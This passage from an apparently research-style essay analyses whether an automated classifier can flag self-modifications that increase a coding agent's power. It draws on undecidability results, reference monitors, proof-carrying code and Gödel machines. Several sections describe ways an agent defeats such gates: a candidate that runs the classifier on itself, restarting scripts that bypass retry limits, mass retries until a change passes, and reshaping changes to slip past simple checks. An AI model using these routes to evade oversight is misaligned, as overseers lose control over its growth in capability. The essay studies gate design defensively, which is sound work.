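Even with equal weights, the answer depends on how one adds up the results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a formula from Heitzig and Potham, log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, in which C(g) is essentially the probability that someone would attain goal g if they pursued it. They apply it to people, but it works for any agent. Larger values of the exponent ζ, which is at least 1, favour being very good at a few things over being fairly good at many. The change lowers the sum inside the logarithm from 1.2 to 1.1 when ζ = 1, but raises it from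 0.72 to 0.85 when ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require an exponent above 1 but leave its exact value to the user.

The length of a test can also change which agent appears more powerful. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 and the explorer has 36, but the explorer overtakes it after round 640. A self-modification that made an agent explore more would therefore look like a loss of power in any short test.

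Some changes, such as adding doors to the junction, cannot lower POWER under any distribution over goals, because an optimal agent can ignore a door it has no use for. Turner and colleagues also prove a weaker result for cases where the options themselves differ. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. This result allows exceptions, such as a distribution that rewards only being in a dead end, which gives the dead end the highest possible POWER.

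An average is a poor basis for a classifier whose dangerous error is missing an increase, because the loss in prose would hide the gain in coding. It would be safer to list the goals that matter, compare the agent's prospects for each one just before and just after the change, and flag the change if any goal has become appreciably easier to reach. This is a version of attainable utility that counts only increases and uses the agent's actual skill instead of assuming optimal behaviour. If coding is on the list, this method flags the trade of prose for coding however the two skills are weighted. It also flags many bug fixes. Someone still has to write the list and decide what counts as appreciable, and the classifier will miss an increase in any ability the list leaves out.

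## What undecidability results show about such a test

Even if people agreed on a definition of power, including the list of goals and the baseline, a classifier would still have to apply it correctly to every change a proposer might send. Proofs in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems programs can solve, show that no classifier can do this for all programs. The proofs are correct, but people often draw conclusions from them that they don't support.

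### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out which a program will do, given its text and input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but waiting can never prove that it won't. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A general method for solving the halting problem would settle the conjecture from those few lines alone.

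Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer in every case, so this question, called the halting problem, is undecidable. The proof still allows many individual programs to be judged easily. For example, a program that prints one word and exits will obviously halt.

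In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to other properties of the function a program computes. That function is the table of the program's outputs, one for each input, with a blank wherever the program never finishes. If some programs' tables have a property and others' lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its table has that property.

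The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program repairs a certain bug. For any program T, we can write a second program that runs T and then repairs the bug. This second program repairs the bug if T halts and produces nothing if T runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T halts, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T. If a program that produces nothing already has the property being checked, the same argument works with the opposite property.

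### A candidate that runs the classifier on itself

Moser and colleagues apply this mathematics to their gate for improvements. Their result becomes one about power if their score J is taken to measure power and "approve" is taken to mean "flag". Their "sound" then becomes "complete" here, and vice versa, but the conclusion is the same because their Theorem 1 is that no gate has both properties.

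Let C be a classifier that always finishes and returns 1 when it clears a change and 0 when it flags one. Choose a weak and a strong way for an agent to behave, such that the strong one has the higher power score, and let the current agent p behave in the weak way. The proposer submits a candidate q that works as follows:

1. It runs C on the pair (p, q), that is, on the proposal to replace p with q itself.
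2. If C clears the change, q behaves in the strong way.
3. If C flags the change, q behaves in the weak way.

If C returns 1, q behaves strongly, so C has cleared a power-increasing change and is not sound. If C returns 0, q does exactly what p does, so C has flagged a change that adds no power and is not complete. The argument does not depend on how C works, so a more sophisticated classifier would be wrong about a different q constructed in the same way.

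Moser and colleagues use a very small case, in which an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Their agent p outputs 0. Because their gate approves improvements, their candidate outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if not. For a power classifier, the candidate instead outputs 1 if the classifier clears it and 0 if the classifier flags it.

The candidate needs its own text in step 1, which looks circular. A program can avoid this problem by storing most of its text as a quotation and using the quotation twice, once as instructions and once as data. Quines are programs that print themselves this way. Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result that, for any computable recipe that turns a program's text into a new program, some program behaves exactly like the one the recipe makes from its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection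 in Large Language Models*, use the same theorem to construct programs that simulate their own code, and they also conclude that improvement is undecidable in general. A coding agent has an easier route, since it can often open the files that contain its scaffold.

The proof requires C to finish, because otherwise q would never get past step 1. The candidate q must contain C or predict its output exactly, and it needs enough time to run all of C and still do something afterwards. The power score must depend only on the function a program computes, so that the proof can ignore the time q spends running C and count a flagged q as equal to p even though their code differs.

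Moser and colleagues have published their three theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so there is little doubt about the mathematics, but its relevance to real agents is less clear. They call the candidate the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns what its evaluator rewards and produces that instead of good work. The resemblance is loose, because the candidate in the proof runs the classifier to get its exact verdict, whereas a language model can only predict the verdict from past ones. The theorem shows that for every classifier, some program defeats it, but gives no estimate of how often a trained agent would write such a program.

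Moser and colleagues also concede that, once the current agent is fixed, Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their Theorem 2 goes further, because it covers a task that looks easier than judging every change. An auditing program receives the proposer's code and must name one power-increasing change from the proposer's list if there is one, and otherwise report that it found none. Translated in the same way as Theorem 1, their result is that no always-terminating auditor can do this correctly for every proposer.

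The proof uses a proposer whose list contains one real candidate followed by infinitely many copies of the current agent. The candidate computes what the auditor will return for this list. If the auditor names the candidate, the candidate behaves weakly, so the auditor is wrong. If the auditor names a copy or reports nothing, the candidate behaves strongly, so the auditor has missed it.

### Random, secret and human gates

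Theorem 1 also rules out a randomized classifier that halts on every sequence of coin flips and, for every possible change, gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3. If one existed, another program could work through all the sequences, add up the probability of each verdict and return the likelier one. That program would be an ordinary classifier that makes no errors, which contradicts Theorem 1. The argument requires the randomized classifier to meet the 2/3 bound on every change, including changes written to defeat it. A classifier could still be right about 99% of the changes that a particular agent proposes.

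Keeping the classifier secret limits who can write the defeating candidate, since the construction needs the classifier's code, but the candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Secrecy also weakens over time, as Moser and colleagues point out, because a proposer learns something about the classifier from each verdict and more from any comments that come with it. A classifier that remembers earlier proposals does no better, since for each state of its memory, some candidate defeats it. Dividing the work between a proposer, a reviewer and a coordinator doesn't help either, because one program can simulate all three.

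The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it does not apply to a test that consults a person. That person can still make mistakes, as when a reviewer with forty proposals to read in an afternoon misses an increase in power for lack of time.

### Fred Cohen's contradictory virus

The argument has a precedent in early computer security. A computer virus infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) supposes that some procedure D can always tell a virus from any other program. He then writes a program that runs D on itself. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, and if D returns "not a virus", it infects other programs, so D is wrong either way. This closely matches the power version, because Cohen's program also does what the test was meant to catch exactly when the test clears it.

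Cohen considers detecting viruses by watching what programs do instead of reading their text, and finds the same difficulty. Viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs, so a monitor has to know which uses are legitimate. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus.

Cohen did not conclude that defence was hopeless. For any particular virus, there is a scheme that can detect it. One of his viruses puts the number 1234567 on the first line of each program it infects, so a modified run command can refuse to start programs that begin that way. An attacker who knows about the check can change the number to 123456. Cohen suggests tolerating both false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch a large number of viruses. He also describes a crude way to remove every virus that started after a given date, which is to delete every file written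 since then, but this produces an enormous number of false alarms.

Virus scanners developed roughly along these lines. They search files for patterns taken from known viruses, and they catch many viruses despite Cohen's proof. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), the computer scientist David Evans draws the general lesson that people should redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice.

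Cohen's proof also applies to power, but the practical success of virus scanners is only an analogy, and a weak one where misses do serious harm. A scanner company can study a new virus on the first machines it infects and send the pattern to everyone else. This works if people can survive the first infections and the virus reappears in a similar form. When a power classifier misses an increase, the system that has become more powerful may also write the next proposal.

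### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the halting problem to harm. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) could always determine whether a program R, given the input D, will harm people. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) and afterwards harms people. This program does harm exactly when the Turing machine halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

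The same proof works for power if the program ends with the strong behaviour instead of the harmful instruction. This proof doesn't require any program to run the classifier on itself. Preventing a proposer from seeing or predicting the classifier would therefore block the self-referring candidate, but it would not make a perfect classifier possible.

Alfonseca and colleagues get from this theorem to the claim in their title by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They write that the best case in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero, which is a much milder conclusion than the one in their title.

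They add that, by Rice's theorem, people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They state the theorem too broadly, as saying that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. The number of states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can count them. Rice's theorem applies to superintelligence only if the definition depends only on the function the machine computes. A definition that included speed would need a separate argument.

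Press reports took the paper as proof that safe AI was impossible. A month after publication, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues tried to address this by assuming a machine that runs arbitrary programs, but replies that people could build an AI that doesn't.

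Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted designs. They accept that formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of programs, works for limited uses such as train scheduling. But they argue that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need unrestricted programming languages and the state of the world as input.

CSER's logic is sound, since a machine that could run any program need not run unpredictable ones. But its remedy would make coding agents much less useful, because writing and running new programs is part of their ordinary work.

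### Programs that people can check

*Design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes CSER's point with a strange program for adding two numbers, *a* and *b*. The program runs some Turing machine for *a* steps. If the machine has halted by then, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. It is a correct adder only if the machine never halts, so no general method can check all such programs. But somebody who wants a calculator can write a program that just returns *a* + *b*.

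A power classifier has a harder task than a person building a calculator, because the proposer chooses the program. The gate can flag every change that the classifier cannot check, so that a proposer that wants a change cleared has to write it in a form the classifier can check, for example with a formal proof attached. A classifier that relies on proofs will still flag some harmless changes.

The theorem rules out a perfect classifier but sets no other limit on how good a sound one can become. If a sound classifier flags a change that people have proved harmless, they can add the change to a list of exceptions. The classifier is then still sound and raises one fewer false alarm. They can repeat this indefinitely without ever making the classifier complete. The proof doesn't determine how many of the changes used in practice would still be wrongly flagged.

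*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as a condition on a model's outputs given its inputs. No algorithm can decide, for every model, whether it is aligned, but people can build provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. The equivalent for power would be a set of permitted edits that add no power, either alone or in combination.

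Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, doubts that such methods can cover systems that keep changing themselves. He treats self-modification as an operation that turns each program into its successor. He applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe after a modification, and argues that no algorithm can decide from a system's present safety whether it has this property. He infers that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

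There is no general method for all self-modifying programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, a program might output a number and then replace itself with a version that outputs the next number. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that every version outputs only numbers.

### What a time limit restores

Strictly speaking, none of these theorems applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A closed machine with finitely many states must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat the same states forever, so watching it for long enough settles whether it halts. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2^128,000,000,000 possible states, so this could take far longer than the age of the universe. Gumbau Mezquita similarly notes that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, but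 that the computation is intractable in the worst case.

Practical tests use a time limit instead. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score J_T, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. A classifier can run p and q for T steps each and flag the change from p to q if q has the higher score. It always finishes and is always correct about J_T. Their Theorem 3 establishes this kind of guarantee for a search through a limited number of proposals, provided the proposer also has a time limit for each one. The limits can differ from case to case as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

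The self-referring candidate q no longer causes an error about the bounded score J_T. Suppose T is a million steps. The classifier spends up to a million steps simulating q, so q cannot run the classifier and still output anything within a million steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, the same as p's, and the classifier clears it. But unless something stops q after a million steps in actual use, it will finish running the classifier, get the verdict "cleared" and behave strongly, which is a real increase in power that the classifier missed.

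The error doesn't depend on self-reference, since a program that did nothing for a million steps and then behaved strongly would also pass. The possibility of such delays makes it harder to clear a change than to flag it. If p is known to score 0, running q until it outputs 1 confirms that q is an increase. But watching q can't rule out an increase, because q might output 1 on the next step.

A developer can close the gap between the bounded score and the true score by having the scaffold stop every run after T steps. The two scores are then equal, at least for the inputs the classifier tried. Without such a limit, the bounded score can keep rising over repeated updates while the true score falls.

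For an agent that interacts with its surroundings, trying every input means following every possible history. Moser and colleagues prove that a classifier can do this exactly if there are finitely many actions and observations, the probabilities and rewards are known, the number of steps is fixed, and computation at each step is limited. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ histories. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

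Nayebi finds a similar boundary for corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. This remains true for programs that can use the results of an oversight scheme such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. Nayebi also finds that a randomised algorithm can answer the question in a reasonable time when the question covers only a limited number of steps. A developer could then prove the answer to an outsider without revealing the model's weights.

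His definition of safety over a limited period requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which test runs alone cannot establish. After 3,000 independent runs without a violation, a tester can be about 95% confident that the probability is below one in a thousand. If an agent misbehaves only when 100 random bits form one particular pattern, the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and ordinary testing will almost certainly never reveal the misbehavior.

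### Increases that a classifier can find by inspection

Rice's theorem concerns only the function a program computes, and some kinds of power are not part of that function. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts software as improved when it solves the same problems faster or with less memory, a change that can leave every output the same. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives another example of a property outside the theorem, whether a program halts within five steps, which can be checked by running it for five steps. Permissions often lie outside the program, in settings that the scaffold or the operating system enforces.

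A question that falls outside Rice's theorem may still be undecidable. The table below gives examples of both kinds, for idealised programs with unlimited time and memory.

| Kind of power | A program can always settle | No program can settle in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Whether the new version finishes a given task within a given number of steps | Whether it is faster than the old version on any task at all |
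| Memory | Whether the change raises the memory limit in the settings | Whether the new version ever needs less memory than the old one for the same task |
| Permissions | Whether the change adds an entry to the list of permissions | Whether the system will ever use a permission it has |
| Skill | Whether the new version passes a given test within a time limit | Whether it would pass the test with unlimited time |

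The proof that the question about speed is undecidable resembles the strange adder. Suppose the old version is very slow. On a task of size n, the new version runs some Turing machine for n steps. If the machine has halted by then, the new version takes a shortcut to the answer. Otherwise it pads its work to take exactly as long as the old version. Both versions always give the same answers, but the new one is faster on some task only if the Turing machine eventually halts.

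When a change affects permissions, a classifier can avoid the undecidable question by checking what the change allows instead of predicting what the system will do. It can flag a change that lets the coding agent open network connections even if the agent never opens one. This suits the definition of power, which counts what a system could do with its permissions. But the list of permissions may understate the agent's real access. If the agent can read a folder that contains the password to another server, it can get into that server too. To find every such route, the classifier would have to determine what programs could do with everything the agent can reach.

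Skill is a property of the function a system computes, but here too the theorem depends on the system having no fixed limit. A language model produces each token, a word or part of a word, with a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the prompt and the answer also have a maximum length, the model always halts and its function is a finite table, so a program could in principle check all of it. In practice, a model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check. The unlimited behaviour comes from the scaffold, which calls the model in a loop and lets it run other programs.

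Rice's theorem also applies to classifiers that read the text of a change. If the current agent is held fixed, any classifier that always terminates, and that clears some replacements and flags others, must clear one replacement and flag another that computes the same function. Otherwise it would decide a nontrivial property of the function a program computes, which Rice proved impossible. If power depends only on the function computed, one of the two classifications is wrong.

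Virus writers exploit this, as Yampolskiy describes, by writing code that changes its own text to hide from scanners while its algorithm stays the same. The coding agent's retry limit is a less exact example, because the two versions don't compute precisely the same function. A rule that flags any increase in the limit will flag the edit to the scaffold but not the script that restarts the agent.

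## Why a trusted classifier has to be simple, and what simplicity costs

A developer can close that gap with a second rule, which flags any script that starts a copy of the agent. The agent could still get its extra attempts from another team's agent, or from a rented machine where the rule does not run, so the developer adds a third rule and a fourth. Each new rule catches more increases in power, but after a few hundred, nobody can be sure which modifications the whole set will allow.

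### The argument from trust

The argument that this trade-off is general has three premises:

1. Safety depends on the classifier's verdicts, so people need grounds for trusting it that do not come from another classifier.
2. Those grounds come from inspecting the classifier or testing it, and both get harder as it grows.
3. Whether a change increases power depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so an accurate classifier needs a detailed model of both.

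It follows that the classifiers people can trust are inaccurate. This limit depends on how much people can check, so better tools for checking would weaken it. It is not a theorem, unlike Moser and colleagues' result ruling out a perfect gate.

For the coding agent, the simplest classifier might be ten lines of code that flag any increase to a number in the scaffold's settings. Anyone can read it in a minute and see that it misses the restarting script. A language model given the proposed change, the scaffold and the agent's logs might well detect what the script does, but nobody can tell from the model's weights which other scripts it would miss.

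A simple classifier can still be sound if it clears only a short list of changes that people understand completely and flags everything else. Its errors are then all false alarms rather than missed dangerous changes, and the argument implies only that there will be many of them.

Safety may not depend so heavily on the classifier's verdicts. A developer who runs the agent in a container and can undo any change has some protection against an increase in power that the classifier misses, but only if somebody notices it. A second classifier can also check the first. This helps if the two tend to overlook different changes, but people need grounds for believing that they do, since two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same script.

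### The regress

Suppose the developer uses the language model as the classifier. Predicting how any change would affect the agent's success at many goals requires an understanding of code, the agent's habits and its environment. Those abilities are much of what makes a system capable. Retraining the classifier to predict better may therefore itself increase power, so something has to classify that change too. If a stronger classifier did this, its own upgrades would also need to be classified.

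A classifier that returns only yes or no, and has no tools or budget, has little power of its own, however sophisticated its judgments are. But a proposer that can query it can generate thousands of candidate changes and keep the ones the classifier flags as increasing power. The verdicts then guide a search for more power, much as benchmark scores guide the search in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A more accurate classifier is more useful for this search, so a developer has to control what can query it.

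Freezing the classifier would end the regress, because it would have no upgrades of its own to classify. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system must keep some parts, such as a verification module, unchanged from one generation to the next, and leaves the question open. But freezing a classifier doesn't show that it was good to begin with, and its model of the system becomes outdated as the system changes.

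The regress can also end at a component that people can check without relying on another program. That component has to be small enough for people to understand all of it.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force had a similar problem with human users. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but gave little protection against a malicious authorised user, who could write a program to take control of it.

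The panel recommended what it called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

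- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can turn it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they have no basis for certifying that it works correctly in every case.

Clark Weissman, a member of the panel, gives the same reason for an isolated mechanism. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, he describes keeping the security controls separate from the rest of the system so that people could check that they were correct and complete.

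Anderson's main example of failure is the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write data on a device, the operating system did it on the program's behalf, mostly with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could itself be considered the security mechanism, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A gate that inspects edits to an agent's scaffold but not the scripts the agent runs has the same flaw as the memory check.

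Testing was another option for the Air Force, but Anderson argues that it would have given little evidence that a system was secure. "Tiger teams" of experts already tried to break into systems, and every attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. If a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because the result depends on the team's skill.

This history supports the claim that people must be able to analyse whatever they rely on. But a reference monitor has a much easier task than a power classifier. It looks up whether a user may read a file, and doesn't have to predict what the user will achieve by reading it. A table can record an agent's permissions in the same way, but not how much a new planning prompt would improve the agent's skill.

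### How much code people have to trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) defines it as all the code that a user must explicitly trust as correct. The paper measures it in lines of code, a crude measure, as Appel and colleagues acknowledge. The first web browsers that could run Java programs averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. Java virtual machines have trusted bases of between 50,000 and 200,000 lines, so at the same rate they would contain roughly 17 to 67 such bugs.

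Appel and colleagues built a system that checks proofs about programs and has a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. At the browsers' rate, even this base would contain about one bug, but it is small enough for people to read in full, so they can realistically look for that bug.

Counting lines of code makes a neural network look much simpler than it is. A few hundred lines can run GPT-2, an early language model, but the model's behaviour depends on 124 million weights. If a developer used it as the classifier, all those weights would be part of the trusted base.

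### Trusting a classifier by its record

People do trust complex things they cannot inspect. A company can trust a spam filter without reading its weights because it can see that the filter has sorted millions of messages well. People could come to trust a power classifier in the same way if they rechecked a random sample of the changes it cleared and found no increases in power that it had missed.

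Such a record is good evidence about future changes only if they resemble the past ones. Moser and colleagues warn that they may not if the proposer learns to anticipate the gate. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose a classifier misses one power-increasing change in a thousand, and an agent tries 1,000 versions of such a change and keeps any that pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

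Appel and colleagues used Twelf, a much larger program, to check proofs for several years. They found bugs that made it reject valid proofs, but never saw it accept an invalid one. They point out, however, that they had not tested it as an attacker would. An attacker can study a copy of the checker and of the compiler that produced it, find a bug, and design an invalid proof to exploit it.

Even without an adversary, a statistical classifier has to raise many false alarms if it is to miss very few increases. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint, calculates how many. Scrivens writes about "safe" and "unsafe" changes, which in the following are changes that do not increase power and changes that do. The classifier reduces each change to a few measurements, and the two groups overlap, so that some harmless changes look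 just like power-increasing ones. Let δ be the share of increases that the classifier misses and h the share of harmless changes that it clears. If the measurements in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the centres are Δ standard deviations apart, then the best possible classifier achieves

h = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

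With Δ = 1, a classifier that may miss 1% of increases can clear about 9% of harmless changes. If it may miss only one in a million, it can clear about 9 in 100,000. Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), found separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three systems. At those separations, a classifier limited to one miss in a million would clear fewer than two harmless changes in a million, which is hardly better than clearing changes at random. All 18 classifiers in the companion paper failed as gates, though by a demanding standard that concerns endless sequences of changes.

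These separations depend on what the classifier measures. One that records only the size of an edit will confuse many changes that a detailed simulation of the agent could tell apart. A developer can therefore increase Δ by giving the classifier a more detailed model of the agent, but this makes the classifier harder to inspect. Scrivens also assumes that changes vary continuously, as weights do, and leaves open whether the result holds for discrete changes. Edits to code are discrete, and for some of them there may be no overlap.

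### How many changes are easy to judge

Judging every possible change accurately would require a detailed model of the agent and its surroundings, but many changes can be judged without one. An agent gains nothing from a change to the colour of a chart that only people look at, and an edit that adds an entry to the list of permissions is easy to flag. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed changes are harmless and simple enough for a short program to recognise. If the program clears those 900 and flags the other 100, the developer needs only enough reviewers for 100 changes and can do without an accurate classifier.

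Recognising easy cases takes some care. Correcting a comment in the source code has no effect on an ordinary program, because the computer ignores comments. But a coding agent that opens its own scaffold reads the comments and may act on them. Removing a tool may also make an agent more powerful, if it kept choosing the wrong tool and now has fewer to choose from.

The share of easy cases also depends on the proposer. A system run to find improvements will propose many increases in power. If the gate applies easy changes at once and holds the others for two days, a proposer rewarded for fast progress, whether by people or by training, will tend to put its changes into the easy form. Some of these changes will be harmless, but others will increase power in ways the short program was not designed to detect.

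Easy cases therefore weaken the conclusion but do not refute it. No simple classifier is accurate for all changes, but one can be both trustworthy and useful if it clears only the changes it can recognise with certainty as harmless. Its usefulness depends on how many harmless changes it can recognise.

### Letting the proposer do the difficult work

The proposer of a change can work out its effects for the classifier, as long as the result is easy to check. Finding a mathematical proof may take years, while checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. The proposer could therefore attach a certificate to the change, meaning evidence, such as a formal proof, that a simple checker can verify.

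*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies this idea to software from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The producer writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy and sends the program with its proof. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the implementation of a simple checking algorithm. A digital signature gives less assurance, because it shows only who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes.

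Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give a small example. The core of an operating system, called the kernel, keeps a table with one entry for each process. Each entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A user may install a program in the kernel to work on the user's own entry. The program may read both words, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. One user submits seven instructions that add 1 to the data word when the tag permits it, together with a proof. Let a be the address of the tag. The check works as follows:

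1. The kernel separates the instructions from the proof.
2. It goes through the instructions from last to first and collects a condition for each use of memory. The program reads the data word at a + 8. It reads the tag at a + 8 − 8, a roundabout way of writing a. A jump skips the write when the tag is zero, so the write requires only that the data word be writable if the tag is not zero.
3. It combines these conditions into one statement, which is that every use of memory is permitted whenever the policy's assumptions hold.
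4. It checks that the attached proof establishes exactly this statement by permitted rules. One step of the proof shows that a + 8 − 8 equals a, which on this processor requires a to be a valid 64-bit number. Another uses the policy's assumption that a nonzero tag makes the data word writable.
5. If every step is valid, the kernel loads the program. Otherwise it refuses.

The proof checker, about five pages of C code, took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof. If the user deletes the jump so that the program always writes, the kernel derives a different statement that needs proof, namely that the data word is writable whatever the tag is. The old proof doesn't establish this, and no valid proof could, because the policy allows the write only for some tag values.

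Producing the proofs takes much more work than checking them. For a set of programs that filter network traffic, Necula and Lee's prover needed 5 to 10 seconds per proof, sometimes with help from a person, while checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula and Lee call automating proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. A small checker can also handle a very long proof. Appel and colleagues' checker took 9.4 seconds to check the steps of a proof that runs to 287,285 lines when written out in full.

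Requiring a proof also removes the advantage of trying repeatedly. An agent that submits 1,000 invalid proofs to a sound checker will get 1,000 refusals, so a capable proposer is no more dangerous here than a weak one unless the checker has a bug. The size of the checker therefore matters a lot. Programs that search for proofs are often huge, but some proof assistants let only a small core, called a kernel, create theorems. A bug elsewhere in such a system may stop it from finding a proof, but cannot make it accept an invalid one. Appel and colleagues mention one such kernel of about 750 lines.

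A machine could also prove their checker sound, but they believe that any program that checked the proof would need a larger trusted base than their checker, and people would then have to trust that program. The compiler is another weak point, since a malicious one could plant a back door while translating the checker. But the translated checker has only about 3,900 machine instructions, so a patient person could read them all. People still have to trust their own reading, but they don't need a more powerful classifier to end the regress of checkers.

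### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses proofs to control self-modification. Its original software contains axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe the machine's hardware, code and knowledge of its environment. It also contains a utility function, such as total expected future reward. A proof searcher goes through pairs of new programs and candidate proofs until it finds a proof that switching to the new program will increase utility and that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal.

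A power gate would need a different theorem, one stating that a rewrite does not increase power. It would also need protection that the Gödel machine's gate lacks. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher, provided the machine has proved that this serves its utility function. Allowing this is consistent with a design whose only standard is utility, but in a power gate it would violate Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. The developer would have to keep the checker, and the theorem it checks, out of the proposer's reach.

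A proof applies only to the exact code it describes, so every later change needs a new proof. Yampolskiy suspects that proving slightly modified code safe may be easier than proving completely new code safe. If so, a proposer could reuse most of the previous certificate for a small edit.

### Stating "no increase in power" formally

Appel and colleagues point out that a checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem. Their own theorem states only that a program never executes an illegal instruction and never uses memory outside a given range. Even so, the formal specification takes 1,865 lines, compared with 803 for the program that does the checking. Only 105 lines of the specification define safety, while 1,465 describe the processor's instructions and what they do. To state a theorem about an agent's power, somebody would have to describe everything the agent can affect, including websites,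 cloud accounts and colleagues. A simple checker therefore still requires a detailed model of the agent's surroundings, as part of the theorem, and no one can write that model.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by asking for a narrower theorem that implies the system's power has not increased. The proposer would have to prove that the new scaffold has the same resources and permissions as the old one, and that it always takes the same actions at the same times, given the same replies from the model and the outside world. An agent that acts identically in every situation is no more powerful than before, whatever goals people care about. The proof doesn't have to analyze the inside of the language model, because both scaffolds send it the same text.

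This theorem would clear a tidier version of the same code but not a reworded error message, because the model reads the message and might fix more bugs with the new wording. The theorem also has a gap, because it treats the agent's scaffold files as part of the outside world and assumes that they stay the same. If the agent can open those files, the tidier code may make its next modification easier to plan. A proposer that cannot get a false proof past the checker can still look for changes that satisfy the theorem but increase power through a gap like this one.

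Changes to a model's weights need another approach, because training nearly always alters some of the model's outputs. Scrivens suggests limiting the size of the change. Suppose a system's behaviour is at least a distance m from anything unsafe, and changing the weights by one unit moves the behaviour by at most L. Then any change smaller than m/L is safe, and the checker only has to measure the size of the change. In a test on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters, this method cleared 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones. That guarantee depends on an estimate of L, and with a proved value Scrivens could give one only for up to 17,408 parameters.

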